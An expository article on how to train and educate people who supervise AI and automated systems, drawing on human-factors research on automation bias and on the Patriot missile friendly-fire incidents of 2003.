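# Training and education for people who operate AI systems

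## Operators, automation and the ways AI systems go wrong

Many organisations now hand part of their work to AI systems and keep a person in charge of the result. That person is an operator, someone who uses or supervises an AI system at work and whose job includes accepting, correcting or stopping what it does. The question of how to prepare people for this job is older than AI. Psychologists and engineers have studied people who supervise automatic machinery in process plants, cockpits and missile batteries since the middle of the twentieth century, and much of the current advice about AI is based on their work.

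People who operate AI systems do very different jobs. A crew member in an air-defence unit watches a display while a computer classifies aircraft and missiles and proposes engagements. A radiologist reads a scan with the help of software that marks possible tumours. An office worker assigns a task to a software agent (a program built on a language model that carries out tasks with many steps) and checks on it from time to time. The time available to catch a mistake may range from seconds for the crew member to a whole afternoon for the office worker. None of these operators needs to be able to build the system they use. The engineers who build such systems are not operators in this sense, and neither are the patients whose scans are analysed.

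### From doing to monitoring

In this kind of work, which engineers call supervisory control, a computer runs the process and a person monitors, directs and overrides the computer. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for the US Army, traces the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan and to space flight. A radio signal can take minutes or hours to reach a distant craft, so people on the ground cannot steer it from moment to moment. Sheridan proposed dividing control between them and its onboard computers.

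Air defence also became more automated, for reasons of speed. Gun crews once found their targets by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them. The Army's Patriot missile system, which attacked friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, lets its crew switch to an automatic mode in which the computer conducts the engagement and the crew watches. Sheridan listed the person's remaining tasks: monitoring, intervening when something is abnormal, learning from experience, giving the computer new instructions, and planning.

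Sheridan drew up a ten-level scale for how much of a job is handed to the computer. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto the action. At level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards, and at level 10 it ignores the operator. Tumour-marking software is at about level 4. A software agent that asks before each step works at level 5, but moves to level 7 or higher if its user turns off the approval requests.

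Automation leaves people mostly the difficult work. Hawley and colleagues use the engineer Jens Rasmussen's scheme, which divides control work into practised movements, following known rules, and solving problems where no rule fits. Automation takes over most of the movements and many of the rules. In 2005, Hawley and colleagues could still treat problem-solving as something only people did. But software agents now plan and carry out tasks, so office workers supervise problem-solving as well as routine work.

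Monitoring an automated system is often harder than it looks. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on process plants and flight decks, explains why. One reason is that, according to laboratory studies, even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the human watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

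Taking over is even harder. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner, and will have to do so when something has already gone wrong. The operator also lacks knowledge of the current situation. Plant operators who ran a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

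Monitoring is also difficult because companies install a computer when it can decide faster or better than a person. Nobody can then verify each decision as it is made, so the operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That is too strong for a plant where a wrong decision soon produces a visibly wrong temperature, but it fits cases where bad output looks just like good output. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also recorded a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once done the work by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

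Her paper argues from other people's studies, and office work differs from running a chemical plant, but some figures from office-type work are now available. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that new users, with around ten sessions of experience, interrupt the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work). More experienced users interrupt it in around 9 per cent, yet they also approve individual actions less often. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report in The Decoder on the same data, says that new users turn on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share grows with experience. Anthropic's explanation is that people move from reviewing each action to monitoring the agent as it runs and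 stepping in when they see a need.

Operators are monitoring AI agents for longer stretches. According to Anthropic's summary, the time before the agent stops in the longest-running sessions rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. That is well past Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention, though a scrolling record of work may hold attention better than a steady dial. The figures don't show whether people interrupt at the right moments, because they include interventions but not the errors that nobody noticed.

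### Relying on a machine too much, too little, or about right

Automation bias means accepting an automated recommendation without checking it enough. For example, a radiologist who would have called a shadow harmless might report a tumour because the software marked it. Complacency means watching an automatic system less closely than it requires, usually because it has worked so far. An air-defence crew member who has seen a thousand correct classifications, for example, might stop checking new ones against the aircraft's height and speed.

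Automation bias and complacency overlap, but an experiment can separate them. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to a decision aid that worked, then made it fail for the first time. The researchers treated the effect of wrong advice as automation bias and the effect of missing advice as complacency. The difference matters to operators because they can question wrong advice they see on the screen, but will notice a missing warning only if they are still checking for problems themselves.

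Experience protects operators less than one might hope. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies up to that time, reports that both complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and simple practice does not cure it. The review also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. But it covers older decision aids and the kinds of training that researchers had tried by 2010, so it does not rule out other kinds of training. Its evidence is strongest against simply telling people to be careful.

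The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, an office worker keeps the correct totals from an AI agent but sends back its paragraph about a customer who does not exist. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of operators trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. General suspicion of automation would have helped the ship's crew, but it would have done harm in the mills.

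Lee and See also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Two problems with trust matter for teaching. Trust is poorly calibrated when it is too high or too low overall. It has what Lee and See call poor resolution when it stays much the same while the system's capability rises and falls. An operator who correctly believes that a system is right nine times in ten, but trusts it equally on easy and hard cases, will still accept its wrong answers.

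The operator needs a mental model to tell the cases apart. A mental model is an internal picture of how the system works, which the operator uses to predict what it will do. An office worker who knows that the agent can read only one folder expects it to miss the price list stored in another. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) place an accurate mental model at the first stage of trust in automation, because it lets the operator understand and predict the system.

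A wrong mental model of a system can be fatal even when everyone does what they should. In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the weaknesses of military AI, describe one of the events that led to this. The ship's Aegis combat system had reassigned the airliner's original tracking number to a distant fighter jet. When asked about the old number, an operator correctly answered that the contact was a fighter and was descending, but this described the distant jet, not the aircraft approaching the ship. Nobody's mental model included the possibility that the system might reassign a tracking number.

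### Hand-written rules and learned behaviour

The main advantage of automation whose rules engineers write by hand is that people can read the rules, as someone could have read the Aegis rule about tracking numbers. Such automation can be complicated, and its rules can interact in ways that surprise its designers, but an instructor can inspect the rules and turn them into a list of things to watch for. Navigation software still computes its routes with explicit procedures of this sort.

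A machine-learned system has no such text. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains the difference for readers without a technical background. Engineers choose a flexible mathematical function and collect examples, each pairing an input x with the right answer y. A learning procedure then adjusts the function's parameters until its answers differ as little as possible from the known ones. For a task such as sorting images into categories, the result is an estimate, based on the examples, of p(y|x), the probability of each answer y given the input x. The system returns the answer with the highest estimated probability.

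They illustrate this with a curve. Suppose the truth is y = x² and the engineers have eleven slightly inaccurate measurements of it. The learned curve follows the true one where the measurements lie close together. In a wide gap between measurements, no data constrains the learned curve, so it can stray far from the true one, but the function still gives an answer there. With two variables, a person can see the gap on paper. But an image has thousands of variables or more, and the gaps in a collection of images are conditions that nobody thought to list, such as an unusual camera angle, a new type of vehicle, or smoke.

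Errors in learned systems tend to cluster. Jatho and Kroll note that an image model trained on one kind of distortion can match or beat humans on that distortion without improving on any other, and that a target-recognition system will offer guidance even when none of its patterns applies to the scene. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide for the operator. In their invented example, a system scores 98 per cent on a test where a trained human scores 88. An operator under fire has to decide about one vehicle, and he cannot judge from the average whether that vehicle resembles the ones in the test.

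A high average accuracy per image can also hide frequent errors per item. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that is correct on 95 per cent of single images, but a large item may need 30 images. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 78.5 per cent. If they cluster, fewer items are affected, but each affected item has mistakes in several images.

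Learned systems also change differently from hand-written ones. Their parameters normally stay fixed after release, so an operator who corrects the same mistake every day should not assume that the system is learning from it. The system changes when the developer retrains or replaces the model. Engineers who edit a hand-written rule can tell operators which rule they changed, but retraining can alter many parameters at once, and the model may then make mistakes on different inputs. When that happens, an operator's experience with the earlier version is less useful than it seems.

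### Limitations and distribution shift

A limitation is a condition under which a system performs worse than its use requires. The same error rate could be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but rule a system out for choosing targets.

*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine report from a conference in September 2025, describes a US Air Force experiment in which vendors and Air Force programmers used AI to match weapons to targets and draw up plans of attack. The algorithm produced a plan in 10 seconds, while a human took 16 minutes. Some of the algorithm's plans were not viable because they called for infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, when cloud can hide a target from an infrared seeker. The general who described the experiment did not say why the algorithm had left out the weather, but he expected that a human would have to check its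 plans for the foreseeable future. Checking them is a large job because, at those speeds, the algorithm can produce 96 plans in the time a person needs to produce one, and only someone who knows how the weapons work would notice the flaw.

One common source of limitations is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it is now given. Stadelmann and colleagues give an example from a "reasoning" language model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. The model was told that a surgeon was a boy's father and asked who the surgeon was to the boy. It answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, and explained that the riddle plays on the assumption that surgeons are men. "His mother" is the right answer to a similar riddle that is common on the web. A small change in wording had made the question unfamiliar, but the model still gave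 the familiar answer, with a fluent reason for it. Newer models may well get this question right, but that doesn't help an operator much in predicting where they will make similar mistakes.

Conditions can also change while the question put to the system stays the same. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a system ranks a site as a likely target because it matches patterns of hostile activity in earlier conflicts. Since those conflicts, a civilian supply operation has begun to produce the same pattern. The recommendation is therefore wrong even though the match is correct, and only someone who knows what has changed on the ground can recognize the error.

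Another general at the Air Force conference, Luke Cropsey, suggested keeping AI to narrow uses, where operators still have a good intuition for what the results should look like. That is sensible, but operators must get this intuition from somewhere, and Bainbridge's worry about skills that nobody practises any more applies to it. Would it come from training (practice with feedback toward performances that someone can specify in advance) or from education (the teaching of knowledge and judgement for situations that nobody can fully specify)? How can operators learn a system's limits when its own developers have no complete list of them? Which qualifications and experience should an employer or regulator require before putting a person in charge?

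## The difference between training and education

Training roughly covers what the operators of an AI system should practise, and education covers what they should learn about, but writers draw the line in different places. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes a traditional view in which training prepares people for a job that a task analysis can describe in full, and education prepares them for a job that it cannot.

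A task analysis lists what a job requires, step by step, and course developers build the training from the list. They specify each performance they want and break it into smaller activities until they reach ones the trainee can already do. Then they devise situations that require those activities. The trainee practises from the simplest activity upwards, with feedback at every level, until the whole performance is good enough.

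This method suits setting up a Patriot missile battery, because the crew follows a set order of steps, if-then rules cover the branches, and an instructor can time the crew and count its mistakes. It does not suit fighting an air battle, where the crew's next action depends on what appears on the display. Several sequences of actions can lead to equally good results, so neither speed nor the number of skipped steps is a good measure of how well the crew decided. Hawley and colleagues warn that a trainee could meet the standard for every task and still not understand the job as a whole. They conclude that Army training must move towards what the Army used to regard as education, because operators now manage the equipment more than they work it.

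Most jobs contain both sorts of work, so it makes sense to apply the definition to individual tasks. For example, an office worker might check an AI agent's totals against the invoices and judge whether its summary of a customer dispute is fair. A colleague could write down a procedure for checking the totals, so the worker needs training for that task, meaning practice with feedback. Nobody could write a complete procedure for judging the summary, so the worker needs education for it, meaning the teaching of knowledge and judgement.

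The "practice with feedback" part is standard in US military thinking. Hawley and colleagues take it from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, and add that simulators and games are not training in themselves but can provide a place for it. The two definitions now differ in method as well as content, since training is practice and education is teaching. Practice at problems that nobody can specify in advance therefore has no obvious name, and much of the disagreement about the two words concerns it.

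### Drill, training and breadth

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguishes training from drill. Drill is repetition until the response is automatic, as when a recruit learns to slope arms by repeating the same motions. Training includes plenty of drill but adds criticism and example, which develop the pupil's own judgement. A soldier needs training to shoot well or read a map.

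Drill produces habits, in which each performance copies the one before. Training produces what Ryle calls intelligent capacities, which people exercise by adjusting each performance in the light of earlier ones. His example is a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark in a high wind, who tests his footing, stays ready for emergencies and learns as he goes.

Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, quote Ryle's description of learning as becoming prepared for "variable calls within certain ranges". A child who can only recite the multiplication tables from beginning to end, and can't work out how many toes there are in a room with six people, has barely begun to learn them. They read Ryle as holding that habit and skill differ in kind, so a person does not acquire a skill just by collecting more habits.

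Ryle also held, as Bäckström and Gustafsson point out, that doing something and judging another person's attempt at it draw on the same know-how. Someone who can tie a clove hitch can also recognise a badly tied one and infer what went wrong. Operators of AI systems mostly judge the system's work and seldom do the task themselves. If Ryle is right, a crew member who has never classified aircraft by hand lacks part of what it takes to judge a computer's classifications. However, he was thinking of people judging other people. A computer may reach its answers in a way that no person would, and may make mistakes that no human beginner would, so skill at the manual job may be necessary but not sufficient for judging the computer.

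R. S. Peters, who founded the Philosophy of Education Society of Great Britain, distinguished education from training by its breadth. He observed that when people say someone trained as a cook, a scientist or a philosopher, they mean the person is competent in one discipline, and they can still ask whether that person is educated. Peters thought an educated person could not be narrowly specialised. *R. S. Peters and J. H. Newman on the Aims of Education* compares his view with Cardinal Newman's idea of education as an "enlargement of mind". Peters also thought that education has no purpose beyond itself and consists of bringing people into activities worth doing for their own sake.

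These views lead to different judgments of the same person. An air-defence officer may study radar, missiles and tactics for years in order to cope with the unexpected. This is education for the job in the sense that Hawley and colleagues describe, but Peters would have called the officer highly trained and asked what else he knew. By Peters's standard, a course that an employer buys to reduce errors would not be education either, because it serves an outside purpose.

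The article *Richard Peters and his legacy* acknowledges problems in his analysis of education. The analysis is hard to apply to operators partly because Peters was examining what people mean by the word "education", whereas an employer needs to know what will help someone catch a mistake. Still, his emphasis on breadth has some practical use. For example, recognising the civilian supply operation behind a recommended target takes knowledge that no course on the targeting system would teach.

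The US military also separates training and education by where people learn. Hawley and colleagues follow the psychologist Donald Norman, who described three phases in becoming an expert. People collect facts, turn them into skill through long supervised practice, and then rebuild their understanding of how the whole subject fits together by exploring it in depth and comparing it with related subjects. Hawley and colleagues say that a traditional training course can cover the first two phases. They assign the third to self-directed study and to professional military education, the formal schooling that the armed forces provide over a career. On this account, every expert needs both training and education, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that assigns each job to one or the other.

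### Skills, rules and problems without a rule

Rasmussen's three levels of behaviour help to show which parts of a job a task analysis can capture. Skill-based behaviour consists of practised movements, rule-based behaviour follows known rules, and knowledge-based behaviour deals with problems that no rule covers. On an air-defence display, moving a cursor to a contact is skill-based, and working through the checklist for a contact that sends no identification signal is rule-based. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when a contact is labelled as a missile but flies at the speed of an aircraft, because the crew member has to reason from an understanding of missiles, aircraft and the computer.

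Rasmussen's terms can be misleading. His skill-based behaviour is close to what Ryle called habit, while a skill in Ryle's sense involves judgement. His knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning with facts, not just reciting them. A person can know many facts about a missile system and still be unable to reason with them when a contact makes no sense.

A task analysis can describe most skill-based and rule-based work. An Army inquiry into the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft complained that crews had practised rote drills instead of high-level judgement. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews* (Hawley and Mares, 2007), a guide for unit commanders, explains the complaint in Rasmussen's terms. The Army was teaching a knowledge-based job in much the same way as it taught crews to set up the equipment, even though combat calls for a wider and less predictable range of actions than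 a drill.

The same problem can be knowledge-based for a beginner and rule-based for a veteran who has seen it before. Training can therefore turn some knowledge-based problems into rule-based ones, which is usually a gain. But Hawley and colleagues cite three reasons from Rasmussen why people who work with automation may still lack the skills for an extreme situation. Instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody knows about. If a predicted fault has never happened, engineers may not know how the system will behave when it does. And once an abnormal event enters the syllabus, crews practise it until it is routine, then tend to treat it as an isolated fault that somebody has already fixed. Simulating the last accident may therefore prepare a crew for little beyond that accident.

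The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine expertise, which is skill at familiar tasks in familiar conditions, from adaptive expertise, which is the ability to work out a response when the familiar procedure does not fit. Rasmussen's levels describe what a person is doing at a given moment, while these two kinds of expertise describe what the person can do. Routine experts may not know that they lack adaptive expertise. Hawley and colleagues borrow the word "experiosclerosis" from Klein and Pierce (2001) for crews who believe they are ready for combat because they are good at the drills.

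Hawley and colleagues say that adaptive expertise has to rest on a firm grounding in the basics, so it does not replace routine expertise. They repeat Klein and Pierce's warning that most crews will not become adaptive, although they could. They blame the long hours of supervised practice and reflection it takes, as well as shortages of expert mentors and good scenarios. They rely on their own observation of Army units and on other people's research, and they did not compare crews prepared in different ways. But according to Hawley and Mares, the US Navy spent more than ten years on research after the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, and similarly concluded that operators of the Aegis system must develop adaptive decision-making.

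Training and education do not correspond neatly to routine and adaptive expertise. To develop adaptive expertise, Hawley and colleagues mostly recommend practice in which crews face confusing scenarios, change their plans halfway through, make mistakes and learn from them. By Ryle's definition this is training, even though nobody can specify in advance the problems it prepares people for.

### Three hard cases

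Suppose an instructor runs a simulator session and, without warning the crew, makes the computer label a friendly aircraft as a missile. The method is training, because the instructor specified the failure when he wrote the scenario. What the crew learns depends largely on the discussion afterwards. If the instructor says only that the label was wrong, they learn about one fault. He can also teach them something about faults they have not met yet by asking what else could cause the same mistake and what other information would have exposed it. Hawley and colleagues estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start trying to beat the exercise.

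A lecture on neural networks, the type of learned system behind most current AI, may fail to educate an operator even though it is general and takes place in a classroom. He might memorise that a network can go wrong on inputs unlike the examples it learned from, then on his next shift accept the computer's identification of a vehicle half hidden by smoke. Ryle discusses a boy who can recite the rules of chess but cannot make the moves. We say that a boy knows how to play only if he makes the permitted moves and protests at forbidden ones, whether or not he can state the rules. By this standard, the operator has learned some sentences by drill but does not yet know how to supervise the system.

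A boy can pick up the rules of chess without hearing them because other players immediately reject his illegal moves. But operators of AI systems often get no such correction, since a wrong output they accept may not be discovered for months, if ever. Practice alone may therefore teach them very little about the system's limits, and somebody may have to tell them.

A course on the known errors of one system has the content of training, because the errors are already listed, and it is far too narrow to be education in Peters's sense. Yet it can prepare operators for unlisted errors if it explains what causes the known ones. An operator who learns that an image classifier fails in smoke can watch for smoke. If she also learns that it fails because nearly all its examples came from clear days, she can watch for fog and dust. Hawley and colleagues report a finding by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder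 (2005) that people can manage imperfect automation, but need to be warned about both the nature and the source of its faults. A list of errors gives only their nature. For a learned system, any account of the source may be partly guesswork, and the list may go out of date when the developer retrains the model.

The name of a course is therefore a poor guide to what it does. It is more useful to ask whether operators who have taken it can handle some cases it didn't cover.

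### The argument from failures that nobody can list

The argument that operators of AI systems need education has three premises:

1. Training covers only what someone can list in advance.
2. Nobody can list all the failures of a learned system in advance.
3. Operators must handle the failures that are missing from the list.

If all three are true, operators appear to need education as well as training. Rasmussen's point about hidden faults, which he made about automation in general, is an older version of this argument. It applies more strongly to learned systems, which have no written rules to inspect.

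The claim about training is too strong. Instructors can vary their scenarios so that crews learn to deal with a class of failures, including ones they haven't practised. Hawley and colleagues want scenario designers to treat the surprises of the 2003 war as examples of a class, because future battlefields will produce other surprises, some similar and some different. Crews can also practise a general response, such as comparing the computer's label with the contact's height and speed. This works even against a fault that nobody has imagined, as long as the fault produces a mismatch that the crew has the time and information to see.

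Ryle spoke of variable calls "within certain ranges". A teacher of arithmetic knows the range, but an instructor of AI operators cannot be sure which situations a learned system will treat as alike. One language model called a boy's father his mother because it answered a famous riddle instead of the easy question it was given. Varied practice best prepares operators for failures that a person would see as related. The premise should therefore be that training covers cases the operator can recognise as similar to the practised ones. That is probably true, but it gives education a smaller role.

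Testing can find many of the conditions in which a system is unreliable, but it may not find them all. Hawley and colleagues call for extensive tests that push a system to its limits, so that commanders and operators can learn where it is unreliable. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, though. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent, such as smoke, rain or dusk, can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and twenty can combine in more than a million. Testers do not have to try every combination if the conditions affect the system separately, but they cannot assume this of a learned system.

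Testers can also estimate how often a system fails without knowing where it fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent test cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 5 per cent. So a system that passes all 3,000 tests probably fails less than once in a thousand cases. That may be good enough for the organisation to adopt it, but the operator still cannot tell which cases will fail. The estimate also assumes that the cases in use resemble the test cases, which is not true under distribution shift.

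The argument requires only that the list of possible failures is incomplete when an operator starts work, and that nobody knows by how much. It holds even if a complete list is possible in principle. The claim is hard to deny for a learned system used in changing conditions. It is less convincing for a narrow system in a controlled setting, such as software that inspects one type of part under fixed lighting, where years of testing may leave very few failures undiscovered.

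An employer could also argue that operators need not handle the unlisted failures. It could restrict the system to conditions in which testers have found it reliable, or have operators pass doubtful cases to a specialist. Hawley and colleagues write that organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines, similarly pass decisions to the people with the most expertise, whatever their rank. A radiologist who is unsure about a scan can often ask a colleague, and may need to know little about learned systems to do so.

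Restriction and referral both depend on someone noticing that a case is unusual. An operator who does not realise that conditions have left the permitted range will keep using the system, and one who sees nothing doubtful will not call the specialist. Software can refer some cases automatically when its estimated probability is low, but a learned system can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Referral also takes time, and an air-defence crew with seconds to decide cannot wait for a second opinion. Where there is time, referral greatly reduces what the ordinary operator has to know, but the specialist then needs the education to handle failures that nobody listed.

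Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if general knowledge also carries over to the task. The premises show that operators need something training does not supply, but not that education supplies it. A person may understand why learned systems fail on unfamiliar inputs and still not recognise such an input at work. Ryle notes that a foreign scholar who has mastered the theory of English grammar may speak less grammatically than an English child. The argument needs evidence that operators can apply their general knowledge, and only experiments on people doing the task can provide it.

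### Teaching about a job instead of how to do it

Hawley and colleagues have the opposite worry, that training may teach people about something and not how to do it. They call this content-based training and count it among the bad practices they saw in Army training. They think classroom teaching is inadequate for skills, because people learn to do things by doing them. Course developers often fall back on content-based training after a poor task analysis, because they do not know in detail what the job will require.

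This is a problem for their definition, because if education suits jobs whose tasks nobody can fully list, an organisation can excuse a vague course by claiming that its operators have such a job. The course might cover the history of AI, explain neural networks and end with advice to think critically, even though the operators' tasks might be quite easy to list. According to Hawley and colleagues, the Defense Science Board found in 2003 that the Army rarely did its task analyses properly, despite having a formal method for them. A company that has only recently bought its AI system is unlikely to have analysed its operators' tasks any better.

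One way to tell whether work calls for training or education is to attempt a task analysis first. For an office worker who supervises an AI agent, a few days of watching the work would probably produce a useful list of tasks, such as checking that every customer named in the report exists, comparing the totals with the source documents, and looking at which folders the agent opened. These tasks are all suitable for training. The remaining ones, such as judging whether a summary is fair, are better candidates for education, and the instructor can teach them using real cases from the analysis.

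Those cases matter because judgement also needs practice. Hawley and colleagues cite research on air defence by Bisantz and colleagues (1997), who argued that people learning to make complex judgements must learn to apply their knowledge consistently as well as acquire it. Trainees therefore need close and continuous contact with an expert coach who can explain why a decision was good or bad. This coaching costs far more than a lecture and is possible only where somebody already knows the job well enough to coach others.

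## The Patriot and 737 MAX cases: poor preparation or poor design

An operator who fails to stop a machine's mistake may have been poorly prepared, or may have had a job that nobody could do well. More training can help a poorly prepared operator, but it does much less for someone who has only a few seconds to decide, a misleading display or no authority to intervene. Inquiries into the Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 and the crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 found faults in both preparation and design. Researchers disagree about how much operators in such jobs can gain from better preparation.

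### Eleven engagements in Iraq

US Patriot units made eleven engagements in the 2003 Iraq war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two (18 per cent) destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who co-wrote *The Human Side of Automation*, gives the count in *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an article for Armed Forces Journal. He was on the Army Research Laboratory team that studied the two incidents.

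The Defense Science Board (2005) still judged the missile defence a substantial success, since the attacking missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. It also counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile the Patriots engaged. Two shoot-downs in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, a rough rate because some flights passed several batteries and others passed none. The Patriot could therefore be right about friendly aircraft nearly all the time and still be wrong in two of its eleven engagements. Most crews would never have seen the computer make this mistake in combat, so their experience gave them little reason to doubt it.

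### A minute to decide

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and it did. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings on the causes.

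The computer recognised missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a reply. Its programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made the criteria broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado did not reply because its transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and saw less of the surrounding air traffic than they should have.

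According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army had studied the system's operators, gives less than ten seconds. The board's estimate is probably better, because the board had witness statements and Hawley mentions his figure only in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and had up to 50 tracks to monitor.

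A better-prepared crew might have waited. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had delayed firing, because the Tornado's flight path was changing. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats and covered too little about false alarms and the threats in Iraq. Waiting would have been risky, though, since a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the battery.

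The board listed eight contributory factors, and the Patriot crew's training was part of one of them. The others included the classification criteria, the missing codes, the faulty transponder and the routes that planners gave to returning aircraft. Correcting any of these might have saved the Tornado without requiring more of the Patriot crew.

### An order that fired a missile

After the Tornado incident, some Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the computer could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), an essay on his 35 years of experience with the system, describes how a unit using this precaution shot down the F/A-18.

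Radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the system's displays. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But their computers were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up an F/A-18 that happened to be there.

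The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. Better preparation might have helped with that. But the standby arrangement also meant that a preparatory order could now have lethal results. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board was judging in hindsight.

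After the *Vincennes* shoot-down of 1988, Hawley and colleagues report, US Navy researchers concluded that ships must train crews as teams as well as individuals, besides recommending practice in adaptive decision-making. In the F/A-18 case, for example, the director and the battery crews could each have known their own jobs well, and the launcher would still have fired if they did not share an understanding of what the order would do.

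### What the Army knew and what it taught

A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles. Hawley recounts in his 2007 review that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and that information about it never reached operator training or procedures. The argument that operators need education because nobody can list every failure does not apply here, since testers had already found this one.

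The risks of automatic mode were also familiar. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is crowded and a track may be ambiguous. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to conduct each step of an engagement, and after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on the mode. Hawley says the Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

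The Army inquiry that criticized rote drills also called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, but Hawley and colleagues quote its recommendation that crews train on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". The report also called for more operator control, so the board wanted changes to both crew training and the machine.

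Hawley's team also blamed both design and preparation. It held that designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. Crews then trusted the automation too much, as their training and commanders had encouraged them to. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he is not a neutral witness. But the Royal Air Force board also criticised the training, and the Defense Science Board wrote in its public summary that Patriot's largely automatic operation was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

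### Weapon Safe and the training demonstration

After the war, the Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, in which Patriot fires at a track only if the operator consents, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. This is roughly a move from level 6 to level 5 on Sheridan's scale. Weapon Safe has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, but without the drawbacks.

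The change made some shoot-downs less likely even if the crews were no better prepared, but it did not ensure that a crew would refuse consent when it should. In the Armed Forces Journal article, Hawley says that his team was mildly surprised by how closely design and training were linked. Changes to the equipment, even those that made it safer, led to new procedures that trainers then had to teach the crews.

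The team and the Army's Air Defense School also ran a demonstration of what they considered proper training. It used deliberate practice, in which trainees work on specific skills for a long time under an expert who gives frequent feedback. The team provided stand-alone equipment and trial course modules, and recruited soldiers who were experts in the job to teach. The participants came from an operational Patriot unit. The team reports positive results both for how well the training worked and for how soldiers received it. But the article gives no scores and mentions no comparison group, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

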